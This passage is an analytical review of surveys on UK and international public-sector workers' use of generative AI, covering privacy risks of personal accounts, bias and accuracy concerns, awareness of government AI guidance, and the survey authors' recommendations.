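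Latham and Montacute make a more specific recommendation, that every school give a member of its senior leadership team responsibility for AI, with time to learn about it, draw up a strategy and support colleagues. This would fill a gap for the 55% of teachers whose schools had nobody in that role. Senior leaders may need some preparation, since 33% of headteachers said they were not sure how to use AI, compared with 26% of classroom teachers.

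The Chartered College of Teaching's *Safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025) offers government-funded training materials, which were updated in May 2026. Staff who complete the training can take a certified assessment. By December 2025, most school leaders in England had heard of the government's AI support materials. Only about half of the leaders who knew at least a little about them had used them, which works out at roughly 37% of primary leaders and 34% of secondary leaders.

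## The 2025 survey: privacy, bias, accuracy and guidance that does not reach staff

For their fourth survey, the Turing team returned to the public sector as a whole and also surveyed workers abroad. Esnaashari and colleagues published the results in November 2026, but the 3,362 respondents had answered in March 2025. That is a long delay when AI use is changing so quickly. Re:State's *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026), a think tank's poll of 1,747 civil servants, put AI use at 82%, up from 30% a year earlier. Although the paper is written mostly in the present tense, it describes what workers did and knew in early 2025.

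### Who answered in March 2025

The team again recruited through Prolific: 999 people in the UK, 950 in the USA, 845 in South Africa and 568 across seven EU countries. The questionnaire took about seven minutes and was in English everywhere. That hardly affects the British results, but the 91 people in Germany and 59 in France who took part had to be comfortable answering in English, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. The team did not weight the answers, so differences between countries partly reflect who replied. For example, 52% of the South Africans were under 30, compared with 12% of the British.

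The UK sample covered more than the five fields surveyed in 2023. Education (29%) and health (25%) were still the largest groups, but the sample also included planners, housing officers and finance staff. Local government employed 47% of respondents, public bodies or charities 22% and central government 21%.

This time the team also put its questions for users to people who had tried AI and given up, about 11% of the whole sample. The 2023 trust question had left such people out. The team also asked them why they had stopped, but didn't report their reasons in the paper, despite saying there that it would.

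The paper's table defines decision-support AI as supporting medical decisions and perceptive AI as helping to run a healthcare service, which looks like wording left over from the doctors' survey. Elsewhere the authors give facial recognition as their example of perceptive AI. If respondents saw the medical wording, a firefighter could easily have been confused. The generative AI results are more reliable because that definition names ChatGPT.

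### What worried them

More than 70% of all respondents, users and non-users alike, were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems. The share was 81% in the EU and 62% in South Africa, so it must have been at least about 70% among British and American respondents combined. More than half of all respondents thought bias in AI systems could be a serious concern in their field. Far fewer, 23% of non-users and 16% of users, were worried about job security.

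Among users, 45% were worried about the accuracy of what generative AI produced. This figure can't be ranked against the other two because it excludes non-users. The worry seems to have some basis in experience. In Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025), a summer 2025 survey of 287 UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs, 42% had come across errors in their work caused by generative AI.

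People who worry about accuracy may still use the tools. In *Using it, not trusting it*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports on 130 Scottish public-sector staff, three-quarters of whom used AI tools approved by their employer. They rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 89% were wary of its tendency to make things up.

Nearly 70% of respondents in social welfare and housing were concerned about bias, compared with 50% in technology and digital services. Country may explain some of this gap, since nearly 60% of the social welfare group was British and about half of the technology group was South African. Esnaashari and colleagues write that regressions including location support their comparisons, but they don't say how large this gap is after adjustment.

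Social welfare staff have good reason to worry about bias, because it is harder to catch than a factual error. If a housing officer uses a chatbot to summarise two tenants' applications, it might make one tenant's illness sound less serious than the other's, yet each summary may look fine on its own. To notice a pattern, the officer would have to compare many summaries of similar cases, which a busy officer is unlikely to do.

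The paper's text reports no result on accountability, so it doesn't show whether workers had become any clearer about who is responsible for a mistake since the 2023 survey and the doctors' survey.

### Why personal accounts make the privacy problem worse

Checking the output helps with accuracy but doesn't protect privacy. If the housing officer pastes a tenant's letter about debt and depression into a free ChatGPT account, the letter leaves the council's systems before she sees a reply. In its *AI Playbook*, a guide for officials, the UK government (2025) warned that OpenAI used what people typed into the ChatGPT website to improve its models unless they opted out. The council can't opt out on the officer's behalf, and it has no record of what she sent.

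An employer that buys a licence can negotiate over these things. *Using data with AI*, the advice that the environment department, Defra, gives its staff, says that data entered into a free or personal account may leave the UK and train the model. The department's own security controls apply when staff use Microsoft's Copilot through their work account, but they must still remove personal data before everyday use. *Using AI for analysis in GOV.UK* says that government analysts must not upload any data to a tool without an enterprise account, because the provider of an ordinary account can keep it.

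It is unclear how many of the workers surveyed in 2025 were using personal accounts. At least half of generative AI users named ChatGPT, followed by Copilot and Google's Gemini, but people can use all three through a personal or work account. Esnaashari and colleagues infer that where employers supply no tool, workers are probably using consumer products on consumer terms. That seems right, because 71% of the teachers who used generative AI did so through a personal account.

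Supplying an approved tool doesn't stop all staff from using unapproved ones. In O'Sullivan's survey, 21% of staff used personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally. Among those who said their organisation's rules were clear and well communicated, almost one in five did.

### Use and employers' backing in the UK

In the UK, 55% of respondents had used generative AI at work and 61% had used AI of any kind, while 36% said their organisation had adopted any AI. At least 25% of UK respondents must therefore have used AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted it. In the EU, only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI, and in South Africa just over half did.

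These are workers' reports about their employers, which can be wrong. A ward nurse may not know what software the radiology department has bought. Adoption also doesn't mean permission, since an employer might buy a triage system and forbid chatbots.

The gap between use and adoption was far from even across the British workforce:

| Field (UK respondents) | Had used AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
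|---|---|---|
| Education | 70% | 27% |
| Public safety and security | 59% | 37% |
| Healthcare and public health | 58% | 33% |
| Social welfare and housing | 54% | 43% |
| Legislation and governance | 51% | 42% |

The authors' account of bottom-up adoption fits education very well but legislation and governance much less well, although only about 80 British respondents worked in that sector.

Generative AI use rose between 2023 and 2025, but by somewhat less than the reported increase from 22% to 55%, because the 2025 figure includes people who had stopped using it. Across the whole sample, about 15% of those who had ever used AI no longer did. If the same was true of generative AI in the UK, current use was about 47%. The two samples also covered different mixes of jobs.

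### The framework and the Playbook

In the UK, 65% of respondents said there was not enough guidance on how to use AI systems, compared with 55% in the USA and 47% in South Africa. The team also asked respondents which official documents they knew from a list. Only 8% of UK respondents, about 80 people, knew the Generative AI Framework for HM Government.

The UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* came out in January 2024 and expanded the short advice that civil servants had received in June 2023. It is for civil servants and people working in government organisations, and is built around ten principles. Officials should know the limits of generative AI, have a trained person review its outputs, keep it out of strategic decision making and also follow their own organisation's policies. Much of the document is about choosing, buying and building systems, so a clerk wondering whether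 she may paste a letter into a chatbot would have to search for the answer.

In February 2025 the government replaced the Framework with the *AI Playbook*. It kept the ten-principle structure but extended it to other kinds of AI, and added case studies and sections on managing risk. Under the Playbook, staff must not enter official information into a public AI tool unless it has been published or cleared for publication.

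The Government Digital Service (GDS) led the work on the government's AI Playbook. According to its announcement, *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), the Playbook is for departments, arm's length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) and other public sector organisations. Anyone can read the Playbook online, but the accompanying courses are on Civil Service Learning, and one reader of the announcement asked GDS to open them to local government staff.

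The survey asked about the Framework a month after the Playbook had replaced it. It did not list the Playbook, so someone who had read only that document would count as unaware.

### Did the guidance fail to reach workers?

Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that staff feel short of guidance mainly because existing policies don't reach them. Their main evidence for this in the UK is that 8% of British respondents said they knew the British framework. That figure is strange, because 9% of the Americans and nearly 30% of the South Africans said they knew it too.

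Some respondents probably ticked names that sounded familiar, or didn't want to look ignorant, since American teachers and police officers are unlikely to know more about Whitehall documents than British public servants do. Esnaashari and colleagues warn that reported awareness is likely to be inflated. If British respondents ticked the box by mistake as often as Americans did, hardly any of the 8% had heard of the Framework. The team could have measured this by adding an invented document to the list and counting how many people said they recognised it.

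False recognition strengthens the case that guidance does not reach staff, since it means the Framework reached even fewer people than reported. A bigger problem is that most of the sample were not the Framework's main readers. Only about 210 of the British respondents worked in central government. Awareness among them could be anywhere from zero to 38%, depending on how many of the 80 people who recognised the Framework worked there, which the published figures don't show. A council care worker might never have heard of the Framework and still have had good advice from her employer.

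Many employers had no such advice to give. The Framework's tenth principle is that readers should follow their organisation's own policies, but only 26% of teachers in the team's previous survey said their school had a policy. Many of the others worked at schools that actually had none.

The government's own user research involved people closer to the Framework's intended readers. GDS (2025) describes two surveys and several rounds of interviews, over six months between 2023 and 2024, with more than 150 participants from over 20 departments. Participants wanted to know how to deal with privacy, bias, plagiarism and security, and those outside digital and data jobs needed clear, consistent guidance. GDS used this research to write the Framework and the Playbook, so it shows why the documents were needed but doesn't test whether they worked.

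Staff can also receive guidance and ignore it. One education worker told O'Sullivan that policy forbade anything unapproved but "everyone does stuff that hasn't been approved". Better communication would not help much in that case. The staff may need an approved tool as good as the one they are using in secret.

The survey therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. A year after the government published a national framework, most British public-sector workers still felt they had too little guidance. The data can't show how much of that was due to poor communication and how much to employers who had written no guidance.

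### Why 32% and 65% are not a trend

In 2023, 32% of generative AI users said their workplace had clear guidance. In 2025, 65% of UK respondents said there wasn't enough guidance. The 65% can't be compared directly with the 68% who didn't report clear guidance in 2023, because guidance can be clear without being sufficient. Esnaashari and colleagues come close to making that comparison when they cite the 32% and add that the frameworks published since then "do not appear to have changed workers' experience much".

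But the questions and the bases both differ, as they do in two later surveys of UK public servants:

| Survey | What respondents judged | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and colleagues, November 2023 | Their workplace has clear guidance on generative AI | 209 generative AI users | 32% agreed |
| Esnaashari and colleagues, March 2025 | There is not enough guidance on how to use AI systems | 999 UK respondents, users or not | 65% agreed |
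| Global Government Forum, July to August 2025 | Their organisation provides enough guidance or policy on safe use of generative AI | 287 public servants, mainly in finance, transformation and digital jobs | 32% agreed |
| Public Sector AI Adoption Index, November to December 2025 | Leaders do not give clear guidance on using AI | 345 public-sector workers | 46% agreed |

A hospital secretary whose trust tells her to use only Copilot has clear workplace guidance. She could still say that there isn't enough guidance available, because nobody has told her whether Copilot may draft letters to patients. She would then count towards both the 32% and the 65%, while a colleague who had never used generative AI could count only towards the 65%.

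Subtracting the 32% from 100% would also count neutral answers as a lack of guidance. In the Global Government Forum survey, about as many people disagreed that their organisation gave enough guidance (31%) as agreed. To find a trend, the team would have had to ask generative AI users to respond to the 2023 statement again, and the UK sample had more than enough of them (roughly 550).

### What the authors recommend

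Esnaashari and colleagues first recommend that governments and employers stop relying on publication alone and also pass guidance on through supervisors, build it into induction and training, and attach it to the tools workers use. They recommend this because many workers felt that guidance was lacking, and because supervisors used generative AI more than other staff (77% against 62%) and said they knew more of the official documents.

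Induction seems a sensible place for guidance. The case for giving it through supervisors is weaker, because they may be especially reluctant to admit that they haven't heard of an official document. They were also more optimistic about AI than their staff (73% against 60%), so they may not always be the best people to explain the risks. Attaching guidance to a tool works only if the employer controls the tool. A council can put a reminder about personal data at the top of Copilot, but not in the free version of ChatGPT on someone's phone.

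The second recommendation is targeted training for frontline staff and for professions such as social welfare and housing. Frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as other staff but were less aware of the guidelines. Social welfare had the lowest use of any profession (49%) and the highest concern about bias.

The training could cover the tasks staff already use generative AI for. Frontline workers mostly used it for emails, documents and reports, and rarely for work directly with the public. Social welfare staff who used it often did so for meeting minutes. The UK government warns that some AI transcription tools join online meetings and silently upload the recordings to an outside service. Uploading a recording of a meeting about whether a child is safe at home is a serious breach, which a short course could teach staff to prevent.

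Finally, employers should track workload and wellbeing as well as output. About 80% of users said generative AI made them more productive, but 29% said it had raised what was expected of them at work, so the authors fear that higher demands will use up the time saved. Most of the users who reported higher expectations were South African. More than half of users in South Africa reported them, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the USA and the EU. British employers might still want to track workload, because expectations could rise as managers get used to faster work, though few British users had noticed this in March 2025.

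The Public Sector AI Adoption Index reaches similar conclusions about guidance, although it starts from different assumptions. According to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), the research company Public First produced the index for the Center for Data Innovation, and Google sponsored it. Google sells AI tools to governments. Public First's *Methodology* explains that the index gives higher scores to conditions that favour adoption, so a worker's doubts about AI lower her country's score even when they are well founded.

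In Public First's UK factsheet, *Public Sector AI Adoption*, about two in five respondents were unsure what they were allowed to use AI for, and 54% had received no training. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, which have much the same weakness as Prolific. But 136 of the 345 worked in national government, a far larger share than in the Turing sample, so it is harder to attribute the uncertainty to surveying people central guidance was never meant for.

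Both teams want guidance to come through managers, and both want training to fit people's jobs. Public First is more specific about permission. It says departments should openly allow low-risk uses such as drafting and summarising, with plain-English rules on data. That would help the clerk with the letter more than another framework would. Public First also calls for quicker approval of new tools and ways to spread them, which would suit the sponsor. None of its five general recommendations mentions workload.

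Anyone in Whitehall who takes up these recommendations will be working in a new structure. Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026) reports that the government has since disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for the Playbook, and created a OneGov Delivery Agency.
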